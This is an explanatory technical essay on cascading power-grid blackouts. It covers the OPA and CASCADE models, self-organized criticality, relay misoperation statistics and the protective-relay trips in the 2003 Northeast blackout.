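The OPA team was mainly interested in how the risk of large blackouts depends on how heavily the grid is loaded. Their simplest explanation uses a model called CASCADE, which has no electrical network. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes a version with 1,000 identical components. Each starts with a random load and fails if its load exceeds 1. A small disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and each failure then adds 0.0004 to the load of every other component.

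The starting loads are spread evenly between some minimum and 1. If the average is 0.6, they range from 0.2 to 1, and an extra 0.0004 takes any given component past its limit with a probability of 0.0004/0.8, or 0.0005. With 1,000 components, each failure causes about half a further failure. Raising the average load narrows the range and makes each failure more dangerous:

| Average load | Further failures caused by each failure | Chance that nothing fails | Result |
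|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Cascades die out, and large ones are extremely rare |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Cascades of many sizes occur, roughly following a power law |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 components fail 80% of the time |

The critical loading here is 0.8. Below it, a cascade tends to shrink at each stage, and above it, a cascade tends to grow until everything has failed. The average number of failures therefore starts to rise steeply at that point.

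Power grids behave less neatly because they have more than one kind of limit. In 2002, Carreras and colleagues gradually raised demand on an artificial, tree-shaped network with 382 buses, without changing the grid. Once demand reached total generating capacity, the program began cutting off load, and the amount rose smoothly. When demand reached 1.45 times capacity, a set of lines reached their limits. With p1 set to 1, they all tripped and the lost load jumped. The jump was smaller with p1 at 0.1, and there was none with p1 at zero.

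How abrupt the second transition is therefore depends directly on the parameter that combines relays with operators. On a more realistic 118-bus test grid, lines reached their limits at many different levels of demand, so there were several smaller jumps instead of one large one.

Random variation in demand brought the two limits closer together. With large regional fluctuations, the 382-bus network reached a critical point when average demand was about 30 percent below generating capacity. The distribution of blackout sizes developed a power-law tail near that point, and most blackouts were large when demand was well above it.

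### What models with explicit protection add

Critical loading also occurs in models other than OPA. Dobson, Chen and colleagues looked for it in three models in *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events* (2002). One of these was a model in which hidden failures spread the cascade, and the OPA team reported similar behaviour there.

Several researchers have tried to make OPA more realistic. In *An Improved OPA Model and Blackout Risk Assessment*, Mei, He and colleagues (2009) called OPA a landmark study but objected that its rules for line outages and upgrades differ significantly from practice. Another extension, for the Kaifeng–Shangqiu grid in China, includes relay protection, automatic controls and dispatch in the fast part of the model and planning in the slow part. The OPA team's 2019 list of main parameters still had none for hidden failures or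 for trips caused by a neighbouring line.

The University of Manchester's blackout model is more detailed. It includes ordinary cascade tripping and sympathetic tripping, in which an outage on one line leads a relay to trip a healthy line nearby. Its AC power flow includes voltage and reactive power, and it has rules for unstable generators, automatic load shedding when frequency falls, and emergency load shedding to prevent a voltage collapse. In principle, the model can therefore represent both a wrong trip like Goshen's and a loss of voltage like the one around Boise.

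Nedic, Dobson and colleagues, in *Criticality in a Cascading Failure Blackout Model*, tested it on a realistic 1,000-bus model of a European grid. According to the 2007 overview by Dobson and colleagues, the average blackout size again rose sharply at a critical loading, and the sizes again followed a power law over part of their range. The overview gives these exponents:

| Model | How a healthy line below its limit can trip during a cascade | Power flow | Network | Power-law exponent |
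|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA | It can't, after the initial outages | DC | 382-bus tree | −1.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Hidden failure exposed by a neighbouring trip | DC | 179-bus western grid | −1.6 |
| Manchester | Sympathetic tripping | AC | 1,000-bus European grid | −1.5 |

In all three, a blackout twice as large is about a third as likely. Adding explicit relay failures made almost no difference to this figure, although the comparison is rough because the networks differ and the Manchester exponent is for energy instead of power. The Manchester model combines so many mechanisms that we can't tell from its results how much sympathetic tripping contributed.

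There is a mathematical reason to expect similar exponents. In a branching process, each failure independently causes a random number of further failures. Dobson and colleagues note that for a very general class of these processes, the total number of failures follows a power law with an exponent of −1.5 when each failure causes exactly one more on average. The exponent is the same whether the failures come from overloads, defective relays or something else. A model can therefore produce a realistic spread of blackout sizes while being wrong about why lines trip.

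### Does growth drive the grid towards its critical loading?

The models show what happens at a critical loading but not why a real grid would be near one. The OPA team attributes this to self-organized criticality, in which a system's own dynamics bring it close to a critical point without anyone adjusting it. In the standard example, someone keeps adding grains to a sandpile, and the slope steepens until avalanches of all sizes carry sand away about as fast as it arrives.

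In OPA, growing demand corresponds to the added sand, and line upgrades to the flattening of the slope. When the grid is lightly loaded, blackouts are rare and lead to few upgrades, so demand grows closer to the lines' capacity. As loading rises, blackouts become more frequent, and the upgrades that follow give the lines more spare capacity. The comparison is imperfect because an avalanche flattens the slope by itself, whereas a blackout only reveals which lines engineers need to strengthen.

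Dobson and colleagues first tested the idea on a 73-bus grid with 108 lines. They simulated 50,000 days, or about 137 years, and recorded 3,926 blackouts. The average line loading rose for the first 20,000 days, then settled around a steady value. Each line's average loading stayed very similar when they varied the upgrade factor over a hundredfold range. *Modeling Blackout Dynamics in Power Transmission Networks with Simple Structure*, a 2001 companion paper by Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, applied the model to artificial grids with a regular layout. On a 94-bus grid, the distribution of blackout sizes closely resembled that of avalanches in a simulated sandpile.

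The 2004 results are more persuasive. Carreras and colleagues let demand and line limits evolve on several tree-shaped networks, then compared the blackout sizes with those from fixed networks set to the critical loading. The two distributions were practically the same, although nobody had set the loading of the evolving networks.

However, the result depends on the generating margin, which they had chosen, and specifically on the ratio of spare generating capacity to the largest daily fluctuation in demand. If the minimum margin is 20 percent and demand can rise 20 percent above its average, the ratio is 1. Around this value, generators and lines reach their limits at similar levels of demand, and the power law appears. At much lower ratios, generators often can't meet demand, so blackouts are frequent but involve few line outages. At higher ratios, blackouts are rarer but more of them turn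 into long cascades.

On a 94-bus network, the share of blackouts with more than 15 line outages rose from about 0.1 percent at low ratios to 0.7 percent at high ones. Carreras and colleagues applied these shares to the United States, which had a blackout about every 13 days, and estimated one very large blackout every 35 years at low ratios and every five years at high ones. The five-year figure is probably too pessimistic, because the calculation uses the same blackout frequency for both ratios, while blackouts in the model are rarer at high ones.

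The result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that more spinning reserve makes large blackouts less likely. The findings probably differ because Chen and colleagues used a fixed grid, so extra reserve only gave it more ways to recover. In OPA, when generation is plentiful, demand keeps growing until the lines limit it. Carreras and colleagues had no economic model of how the generation margin changes over time, so this part of the grid didn't organise itself.

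### Objections and replies

A power law in real blackout records doesn't prove that the grid organised itself in this way. Stubna and Fowler obtained a similar distribution from a theory called highly optimized tolerance. They assumed that engineers distribute limited resources to contain blackouts at the lowest total cost, and that blackouts spread in one dimension. Dobson and colleagues report that this theory can fit the North American records if two parameters are adjusted, and that it fits better if some of the resources are badly placed. They present the theory as an alternative and don't claim to have ruled it out. In 2004, the OPA team conceded that nobody could prove unequivocally that even their own model was a case of self-organized criticality.

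A real grid also may not have time to reach the equilibrium. The first simulation needed about 55 years of constant growth under unchanging rules, and over such periods real grids have seen new technology, regulations and market structures. Carreras and colleagues wrote that it is "arguable" whether a real grid ever reaches a steady state. They used the steady part of each simulation because they needed enough blackouts for reliable statistics. The 2007 overview still described the question as open, and defended operation near equilibrium only as the simplest available assumption.

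The rule for upgrades can also be criticised, since utilities don't wait for a blackout before they strengthen a line. The OPA team replies that near misses and simulated blackouts prompt similar, if weaker, responses, and that the model treats all of them together. The model also strengthens lines the day after a blackout, although a real project can take years. Carreras and colleagues think this does little harm because demand grows slowly by comparison. That defence is convincing for a corrected setting or a new alarm, which engineers can put in place within months, but less so for a new transmission line.

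Finally, the argument depends on demand continuing to grow. If growth stopped, OPA would still strengthen lines after each blackout, but nothing would use up the extra capacity, so blackouts caused by overloads would become steadily rarer. Dobson and colleagues accept that drastic energy saving or widespread local generation could suspend the growth, but they considered it safer to assume that North America's long-term trend would continue.

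If the feedback does operate in real grids, preventing small blackouts could make large ones more common. In an experiment on the 118-bus grid, the OPA team stopped overloaded lines from tripping whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded. They interpreted this change as better system operation, not better relays. Small blackouts became less common, but once the grid settled into a new equilibrium, large ones were more common than before. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until a much bigger fire becomes likely.

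Repairing defective relays could similarly reduce blackouts at first, then lead to fewer upgrades and more heavily loaded lines. OPA has no parameter for a defective relay, so it can't be used to test this. Chen and colleagues' model has one, but its grid never grows.

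## How often do relays misoperate, and do the models assume the right rates?

Chen and colleagues gave each exposed line a 1 percent chance of tripping wrongly, although they had no data on how often this happens. North American utilities now report about 1,100 misoperations a year on the high-voltage grid, which makes a rough check possible, but nobody records how many lines a fault exposes. The 1 percent figure fits the reports if each fault exposes about four lines, but it is more than ten times too high if each fault exposes 40.

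### The three-quarters figure

Writers on blackouts often repeat that relays were involved in about three quarters of major disturbances. The figure appears in Phadke and Thorp's 1996 article, *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, which cites a study of disturbances that the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) reported from 1984 to 1988. Relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75 percent of the major ones. The abstract doesn't give the number of disturbances or define involvement.

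Relay involvement is a loose test, because relays trigger almost every automatic line outage, including the correct ones. Even if the study counted only misoperations, a disturbance would qualify whether the relay started it, spread it or made little difference. The disturbance of 2 July 1996 would certainly qualify, even though weak voltage support did much to spread it.

The figure also leaves out misoperations that didn't lead to a major disturbance. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), misoperations occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission events (57 percent) that met its reporting criteria in 2024. But utilities reported 1,085 misoperations that year. If each of the 34 events included one or two of them, only 3 to 6 percent of misoperations were part of such an event. Most misoperations therefore have no serious consequences.

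### The official misoperation rate

NERC judges all the relays protecting a piece of equipment together. If one relay fails but another clears the fault in time, NERC records no misoperation, so its count misses many defects hidden by redundancy. *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Sticht, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, explains that NERC also excludes trips that technicians cause while working on site and counts repeated misoperations of the same protection system within 24 hours as one. The Goshen relay's two wrong trips, on successive afternoons in July 1996, would have been a borderline case under the 24-hour rule.

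The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protection systems operated. NERC's counts give these rates:

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The decline in the misoperation rate in 2024 is statistically significant, but about 70 percent of the drop from 2023 came from the rise in operations. Relays operate more often in a year with more lightning and more trees falling on lines, which lowers the rate even if the relays are no better.

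The opposite happened in the Northeast, where the rate rose from 8.3 to 12.3 percent in a year. Misoperations increased from 145 to 191, partly because of flooding, while operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559. NERC attributes the fall in operations to milder conditions, better vegetation control or new investment, all of which are good for the grid.

ReliabilityFirst, the reliability body for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region, describes the same effect in its *2025 Misoperation Assessment*. Misoperation rates are higher in the first and last quarters of the year, when relays operate less. They are also much higher on 500- and 765-kilovolt equipment (roughly 12 to 30 percent) than on 138-kilovolt equipment (4.4 to 9.7 percent). ReliabilityFirst is still more concerned about the 138-kilovolt equipment, which has the most misoperations.

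Counts of misoperations avoid this problem. In ReliabilityFirst's region, they fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. Early figures for 2025 are mixed. In Texas the rate rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a western rate of 4.3 percent for the fourth quarter. NERC published a new national report in June 2026. The American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of its main findings focuses on generator outages, data centres and batteries, and doesn't mention relays.

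### What goes wrong

Sticht found that about 95.5 percent of the misoperations utilities reported from 2016 to 2020 were unnecessary trips, 3.1 percent were failures to trip and 1.4 percent were slow trips. Simulators that include only unnecessary trips therefore cover nearly all misoperations, though a failure to trip can be more dangerous. In 2024, a protection system in ReliabilityFirst's region failed to disconnect a generator during a fault because of an uncorrected mistake by personnel. The failure scored 0.94 on NERC's scale of likely impact, where 1 is the worst.

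The table compares Sticht's causes with those in WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), which covers the western grid.

| Cause | North America, 2016–2020 | Western grid, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | 23% | 41% |
| Relay failure or malfunction | 19% | 14% |
| Communication failure | 11% | 7% |
| Faulty current or voltage signals to the relay | 10% | 8% |
| Mistakes left behind after work on site | 10% | 8% |
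| Design or logic errors | 8% | 7% |
| Faulty battery supply or control wiring | 4% | 3% |
| Unknown or other | 15% | 11% |

NERC has no category for hidden failures, and many of these defects were probably never hidden. In Sticht's data, 52 percent of misoperations were unnecessary trips during a fault on other equipment, which is how a hidden failure typically appears. Another 43 percent were unnecessary trips without a fault. Hidden failures may have caused some of these too, since heavy load can expose a defect.

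WECC's figures for 2024 show which defects tend to wait for a fault:

| Cause | Wrong trip during a fault elsewhere | Wrong trip without a fault | Failed or slow trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, logic or design | 70 | 25 | 9 |
| Relay failure | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Communication failure | 4 | 12 | 0 |

Most hidden failures on the western grid today are therefore probably engineering mistakes, not the stuck contacts and broken timers that fill Tamronglak's catalogue.

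### How digital relays changed the defects

Digital relays account for much of this change. In Sticht's data, incorrect settings on digital relays caused 21.4 percent of all misoperations, and failures of the relays themselves caused 9.8 percent. For electromechanical relays, the corresponding figures were 1.2 percent and 6.6 percent.

Digital relays were responsible for at least 59 percent of misoperations, but we can't tell from Sticht's data whether they are less reliable, because it doesn't include how many relays of each type were in service. On the western grid, all 104 misoperations from settings, logic or design errors in 2024 involved digital relays. WECC thinks this is largely because they are so widespread and because most new installations use them.

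A digital relay has many more settings to get wrong than an electromechanical one, and its self-tests don't detect unsuitable settings. WECC also suggests that engineers are unfamiliar with configuring the new relays and that experienced staff are leaving.

The share of true hardware failures may be even lower than reported. WECC warns utilities to check a relay's settings and logic before blaming the relay itself, and notes that in 2024 many utilities replaced the relay without finding out why it had failed.

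### From misoperations to a simulator's probability

A simulator needs the probability that an exposed relay trips wrongly, which is the number of wrong trips divided by the number of exposures. Utilities report wrong trips, but they don't file a report when a fault occurs and a neighbouring relay correctly does nothing, so the number of exposures is unknown. NERC's rate of 5.6 percent can't be used as this probability, because its denominator is the number of trips that happened.

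The 2024 figures show how much this matters. If 52 percent of the 1,085 misoperations were wrong trips during faults elsewhere, as in Sticht's data, there were about 570 of them. Subtracting all misoperations from the 19,370 operations leaves about 18,300, and for simplicity each can count as a correct trip that exposed other lines. The result depends on how many:

| Lines exposed by each correct trip | Exposures in a year | Chance of a wrong trip per exposure |
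|---|---|---|
| 4 (only lines that share a bus with the tripped line) | 73,000 | 0.8% |
| 40 (also lines several buses away) | 730,000 | 0.08% |

The first trip exposed four relays in Bae and Thorp's small example. Forty might be more realistic for relays that respond to low voltage or high current over a wide area. The calculation is rough, partly because only 58 percent of the misoperations in Sticht's data involved line protection. Counting only those would reduce both probabilities by about two fifths.

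Chen and colleagues' value of 1 percent is close to the result for four exposed lines, the case that best matches their exposure rule. The 9 percent that Bae and Thorp used in one run is much too high as an average. With four exposed lines, it would produce about 6,600 wrong trips a year, six times the total number of misoperations of all kinds.

Outage records provide a separate check. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, examined 19 years of outages on the Bonneville Power Administration's grid in the Northwest and 12 years in and around New York. They grouped connected lines that went out within the same minute. On both grids, 93 percent of the groups contained one line, and the other 7 percent contained two or more.

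If each initial outage exposes four lines and each exposed line has a 1 percent chance of tripping wrongly, a further outage would follow about 4 percent of the time. With a 9 percent chance per line, one would follow 31 percent of the time. The observed rate of 7 percent corresponds to just under 2 percent per exposed line. The true chance of a wrong trip should be lower, because some of the extra lines tripped correctly, for example when lightning caused several faults at once.

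For ordinary faults, 1 percent is a reasonable value under the adjoining-lines rule. It could still be too low during a cascade, when currents are higher and voltages lower than in almost any of the recorded events. A wrong setting that has caused no trip in hundreds of ordinary faults may cause one under those conditions. The records contain too few cascades to measure the misoperation rate during them.

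Chen and colleagues' historical check used major disturbances and gave an estimate of about 2 percent, based on five relay failures in each. PSERC (2002) mentions disturbances with six or seven relay failures. If that were typical, the same calculation would give 4 to 7 percent, but it would still rest on the same doubtful assumption about cycles.

Dobson and colleagues avoid having to count exposures. Their model starts with one lost line and adds others at random, so that the groups of lost lines match the sizes and shapes of those in the utility records. The model needs no data on individual relays, but it doesn't separate correct trips from misoperations, so it can't predict how much improving relays would help.

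### Are misoperations independent?

Dobson and colleagues' New York outage counts cast some doubt on the simulators' assumption that wrong trips are independent. A second line was lost in 7 percent of outage groups, a third in 18 percent of the groups with at least two losses, and a fourth in 19 percent of those with at least three.

We should expect some increase because two tripped lines expose more neighbours than one, but on most grids the second line would at most double the number exposed. Something else probably makes outages cluster, though it may not be the relays. In the Bonneville data, dispatchers attributed 15 percent of the outages in groups of three or more lines to lightning and 12 percent to remedial action schemes. An earthquake caused one of the largest groups.

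More direct evidence that relays share defects comes from ReliabilityFirst's region, where several utilities investigated repeated misoperations on capacitor banks, which support voltage. One cause was that the design of their digital relays didn't suit ungrounded banks. Every relay of that design would have the same limitation on an ungrounded bank. WECC also tells utilities to track known problems with particular relay models and versions of their firmware, the software built into the relay, but it doesn't say how many misoperations these problems have caused.

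Engineering practice can also introduce the same mistake in many places. WECC recommends standard templates for settings because they reduce human error, but an error in a template affects every relay set from it. On the western grid, misoperations from incorrect settings varied between 55 and 88 a year from 2020 to 2024. Independent errors averaging 71 a year would typically vary by about eight in either direction. The actual variation was wider, which suggests a common influence, such as a wave of new installations, but five years of data are too few to establish one.

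Misoperations are also concentrated among certain owners. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* describes how the Midwest's reliability body approached the companies responsible for about 80 percent of the region's misoperations over five years. These companies may have worse practices or simply own most of the equipment.

The same relay can also misoperate again before anyone repairs it. ReliabilityFirst warns that utilities often put equipment back into service quickly, without a thorough diagnosis, and then have another misoperation. NERC lists repeat misoperations as one reason for the Northeast's high count in 2024.

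The national totals look more like independent errors. They varied between 1,085 and 1,172 over five years, about as much as chance alone would produce. However, annual totals can't show whether two relays failed in the same disturbance. NERC's database records the time of each misoperation, which could help show this, but NERC treats individual reports as confidential and masked several fields in the data it gave Sticht. Researchers outside the industry therefore can't easily count how often relays with the same settings or firmware have tripped wrongly together.

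## What did relays do in the 2003 Northeast blackout?

Relays disconnected hundreds of lines and generators on 14 August 2003, but investigators traced none of the decisive line trips to a defective relay. The first high-voltage lines to trip had touched trees, and their relays were clearing real short circuits. Many of the later trips that spread the blackout beyond Ohio occurred because relays could not distinguish heavy load at low voltage from a distant fault. These were unwanted correct operations, in which a relay follows its settings but makes the disturbance worse.

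The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) agrees on most points but isn't independent confirmation, because NERC's engineers did much of the Task Force's analysis. The blackout affected about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. The Task Force puts the lost load at 61,800 megawatts, and NERC at more than 70,000. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

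### An hour and a half without alarms

The trouble began in the territory of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. At 13:31, protection equipment shut down one of its generators, Eastlake 5, to keep the windings from overheating while the unit was under strain from supporting a falling voltage. FirstEnergy then had to import more power over its transmission lines.

Shortly after 14:14, the control room's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it and overflowed its buffers. The server running the software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08, and its diagnostics looked normal. The alarms still weren't working, but the technicians didn't ask the operators about them.

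FirstEnergy's alarm system had stopped without any warning to the operators, who took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, phoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had seen no alarm and discounted the report. Nobody in the control room recognised the computer problem until about 15:42. The fault was in the alarm system rather than a relay, but it had the main feature of a hidden failure, since a broken alarm system looked the same as a working one with nothing to report.

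### Three lines and three trees

FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines in 36 minutes:

| Time | Line | Load when it tripped, as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

All three lines had touched trees. A tree-trimming crew working nearby saw the contact on Hanna–Juniper. For the other two lines, investigators matched the relay recordings to burned or damaged trees. Star–South Canton had already tripped and reconnected three times that afternoon, burning back the branches each time.

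Lines sag as they heat up, and each outage pushed more current through the remaining lines, so the earlier tree contacts helped cause the later ones. FirstEnergy's ratings assumed that a wind of 6.3 feet per second would cool the conductors, but the wind in parts of the Akron area was between 0 and 2 feet per second. The percentages for the second and third lines therefore probably understate how hot those lines were. The Task Force still blames the trees rather than the sag, because the trees had grown far into the space that should have been clear. There had been no sustained outage known to involve a tree on any of the three lines since the start of 2001.

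The lost power moved onto the 138-kilovolt network, where the first of sixteen lines tripped at 15:39. Many of these lines were badly overloaded and sagged into trees or lower-voltage lines beneath them. The Dale–West Canton line carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it touched a tree at 16:05:55.

Circuit breakers caused further losses. At the Canton Central substation, a breaker operated so often that its air pressure fell too low for it to trip reliably, and the transformers there disconnected. At 15:59 a breaker failed at West Akron, and the substation's other breakers opened in response, which disconnected five lines at once. By the end of this phase, customers in and around Akron with a combined demand of about 600 megawatts had lost power.

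### How a distance relay can mistake load for a fault

Most transmission lines have a distance relay at each end. It divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance. During a short circuit, this is roughly proportional to the length of line between the relay and the fault, so a low value means that the fault is close. The relay checks the result against three zones:

| Zone | Reach | Delay before tripping |
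|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the line | None |
| 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | Short |
| 3 | Well beyond the far end | 1 to 2 seconds |

Zone 3 is a backup for relays and breakers further away.

When there is no fault, the apparent impedance depends on the load:

impedance in ohms = (voltage in kilovolts)² / apparent power in megavolt-amperes

A 345-kilovolt line carrying 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) at full voltage has an apparent impedance of 345²/1,000, or about 119 ohms. If the load rises by half to 1,500 MVA and the voltage falls to 85 percent, the apparent impedance drops by more than half, to about 57 ohms, because it varies with the square of the voltage. A relay whose zone 3 extends to 60 ohms would then trip although nothing is wrong with the line, a problem engineers call load encroachment.

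The simple formula leaves out the angle of the impedance, which measures how far the current lags behind the voltage. The lag is typically around 80 degrees for a fault on a high-voltage line and much smaller for ordinary load. A common type of distance relay uses this difference by making each zone a circle that reaches furthest at the fault angle. If the reach is 100 ohms at 80 degrees, the reach at another angle θ is 100 × cos(80° − θ):

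- 17 ohms at 0 degrees
- 64 ohms at 30 degrees
- 87 ohms at 50 degrees

Reactive power increases the lag, so a line carrying a lot of it is more likely to trip than one carrying the same apparent power with less lag.

### From Ohio to New York in seven minutes

All these conditions were present on the Sammis–Star line, the last 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the southeast. According to the Task Force's model, its current was 120 percent of FirstEnergy's emergency rating, and the voltage at the Star end had fallen to 90.8 percent. NERC puts the overload at 130 percent. The rating of 1,310 MVA corresponds to 91 ohms at full voltage, so with the Task Force's figures, the apparent impedance at Star was about 91 × 0.908/1.2, or 69 ohms. Reactive flow on the line was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped the line, although there was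 no fault and no major power swing.

For the next three minutes the grid stayed fairly stable. Lines tripped one after another, but the flows settled after each loss. At 16:09:06 a zone 3 relay tripped the East Lima–Fostoria Central line, whose voltage was at about 80 percent. That cut the main route into Cleveland and Toledo from the south and west, and the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 to 2,300 megawatts.

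The cascade then sped up. Three lines in southern Michigan tripped within a second, starting at 16:10:36. Two more tripped by 16:10:38.4, cutting Detroit off from western Michigan. A fifth of a second later, a zone 3 relay tripped the Perry–Ashtabula–Erie West line, the last 345-kilovolt link between Cleveland and Pennsylvania. Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland could now draw outside power only through Ontario, and 3,700 megawatts surged from there into Michigan. Within about a second, the flow had reversed to 2,100 megawatts from Michigan into Ontario.

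Generators in different areas were now falling out of step. The resulting swings in voltage and current can move the apparent impedance into a relay's zones even when the average load is moderate. Long lines are especially vulnerable because their zones cover a wider range of impedance. At 0.6 ohms a mile, zone 1 would extend to about 99 ohms on the 207-mile line from Homer City, Pennsylvania, to Stolle Road, New York, but to only about 1 ohm on a two-mile line between New York and Ontario. Zone 1 has no delay, so the Homer City line and another long line beside it tripped almost immediately.

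By 16:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too little generation to meet its load. Relays disconnected thousands of megawatts of customer load to restore the balance, but frequency and voltage swung too widely, and the area broke into smaller islands. Most of New England and part of western New York kept their power. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 plants had shut down.

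### Which trips were hidden failures?

The two reports give enough detail to classify most of the important trips:

| Time | Equipment | Why it disconnected | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5 generator | Protection against overheating while the unit held up voltage | Probably an unwanted correct operation |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three 345-kV lines | Contact with trees | Correct clearing of real faults |
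| 15:39 to 16:05 | Many 138-kV lines | Contact with trees or other lines | Correct clearing of real faults |
| 15:59 | Five lines at West Akron | Breaker failure | Probably correct backup operation |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Zone 3, overload and low voltage | Unwanted correct operation |
| 16:08:59 | Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum | Ground faults and zone 3 | Mixed |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima–Fostoria Central | Zone 3, high current and low voltage | Unwanted correct operation |
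| 16:10:36 | Lines at Argenta, Michigan | Zone 2 with an unusually long reach | Unwanted correct operation, or a hidden failure if unsuitable settings count |
| 16:10:38.6 | Perry–Ashtabula–Erie West | Zone 3 | Unwanted correct operation |
| 16:10:39 | Two Homer City lines | Zone 1, power swing | Correct operation with mixed effects |
| During the first large surge | 380 MW of generators in eastern Canada | Automatic scheme for the loss of a line that was still in service | Possible hidden failure |

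A single label doesn't always describe why a line tripped. The Galion line first tripped on a ground fault, reconnected, tripped again on zone 3 after another attempt to reconnect, and finally disconnected on a ground fault at the other end. The Task Force's list of events counts it simply as a zone 3 trip, which exaggerates the role of load encroachment.

The Homer City trips cut New York off from Pennsylvania. This contributed to the blackout on one side of the boundary and helped protect the other side, so whether the trips count as unwanted depends on which side you consider.

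The best candidate for a hidden failure is the Canadian scheme. New Brunswick Power had designed it to shut down selected generators if the 345-kilovolt link to New England failed, but the power surge triggered it while the link was intact. If the scheme inferred the loss of the link from measurements that a surge could also produce, that weakness would be a hidden failure. This is a guess, because the Task Force doesn't explain the scheme's logic.

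FirstEnergy attributed one of the Hanna–Juniper line's six outages in 2001 to a relay failure and two to misoperations of a relay scheme. On the day of the blackout, however, the line's relays tripped it correctly. By contrast, two defective relays acting within two seconds of each other set off the disturbance of 2 July 1996.

### Did the decisive relays obey their settings?

The Task Force counted 14 lines that tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays with a similar reach, between the loss of Sammis–Star and 16:10:38.6. It concluded that "all of these relays operated according to their settings". The evidence for Sammis–Star is strong because investigators had the line's loading, the voltage and the relay's tripping zone. The same conditions could also plausibly trip similar relays one after another.

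But the finding doesn't mean the settings were suitable. The Task Force itself said zone 3 shouldn't trip a line in typical emergency conditions. In Michigan, several zone 2 relays reached more than 200 percent beyond their own lines, with no intentional delay. Engineers had set them this way to provide backup if a breaker failed at a distant substation. After the blackout, Consumers Power, which maintained the lines, reduced the reach from 88 to 55 ohms.

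The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much that change helped. In the worst case, where the current lags as far as it does in a fault, a load of about 980 MVA at 85 percent voltage would fall within a reach of 88 ohms. With a reach of 55 ohms, the load would have to be about 1,560 MVA.

Elizondo de la Garza would probably have classed the Michigan settings as hidden failures. They don't meet the narrower definition, because the relays worked correctly with poorly chosen settings. Anyone with those settings could have calculated that an 88-ohm reach was vulnerable to heavy load.

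The evidence is much weaker for generators. Owners gave no useful explanation for 40 percent of the units that shut down, so hidden failures could have contributed there. However, most of these unexplained trips were probably consequences of the cascade, because only 29 generators tripped between the loss of Sammis–Star and the start of the large power swings, while 431 tripped after the Northeast had separated. The responses from other owners again suggest that settings were the problem. Some relays tripped their generators when voltage fell to 90 percent or higher, although the Task Force saw no reason to set this threshold above 80 percent. Other generators tripped before automatic load shedding could restore the balance between supply and demand.

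The Task Force called the zone 2 and zone 3 relays "the common mode of failure" that accelerated the blackout's geographic spread. This was a common-cause failure without a broken component, since the relays responded to overload in the same way and the same event pushed one line after another into the conditions that triggered that response. A model that treated the 14 trips as independent events, each with a 1 percent chance, would calculate the probability of all of them happening as one in 10²⁸.

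### Would different settings have prevented the blackout?

The Task Force was certain that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though it didn't think they caused it. It argued that without the zone 2 and zone 3 trips, overloaded lines might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something below. The Dale–West Canton line had lasted about that long. The grid would probably have remained stable after each loss, leaving time to relieve the remaining lines by cutting off some customers.

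It isn't clear that anyone would have used the time. Sammis–Star had been overloaded since 15:41, and FirstEnergy's operators cut off no load in the 24 minutes before it tripped. By about 15:45 a supervisor had told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but the operators never declared an emergency. The Task Force estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron would have brought Sammis–Star down to 101 percent of its rating and prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy could disconnect only a few of its customers by remote control, and no scheme existed to disconnect customers automatically when voltage fell.

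Better relay settings would therefore have helped most alongside automatic load shedding. NERC's simulations suggest that load shedding triggered by low voltage might have operated by the time the East Lima–Fostoria Central line tripped, and reduced or eliminated the later overloads. With the existing relay settings, people and slower automatic controls had little time to act.

### The relay loadability standard

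NERC later addressed load encroachment in its standard PRC-023. Under the main criterion, a line's relays must not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating for a period of about four hours. Engineers check this at 85 percent voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees. The standard also offers alternative criteria for lines where this one is impractical.

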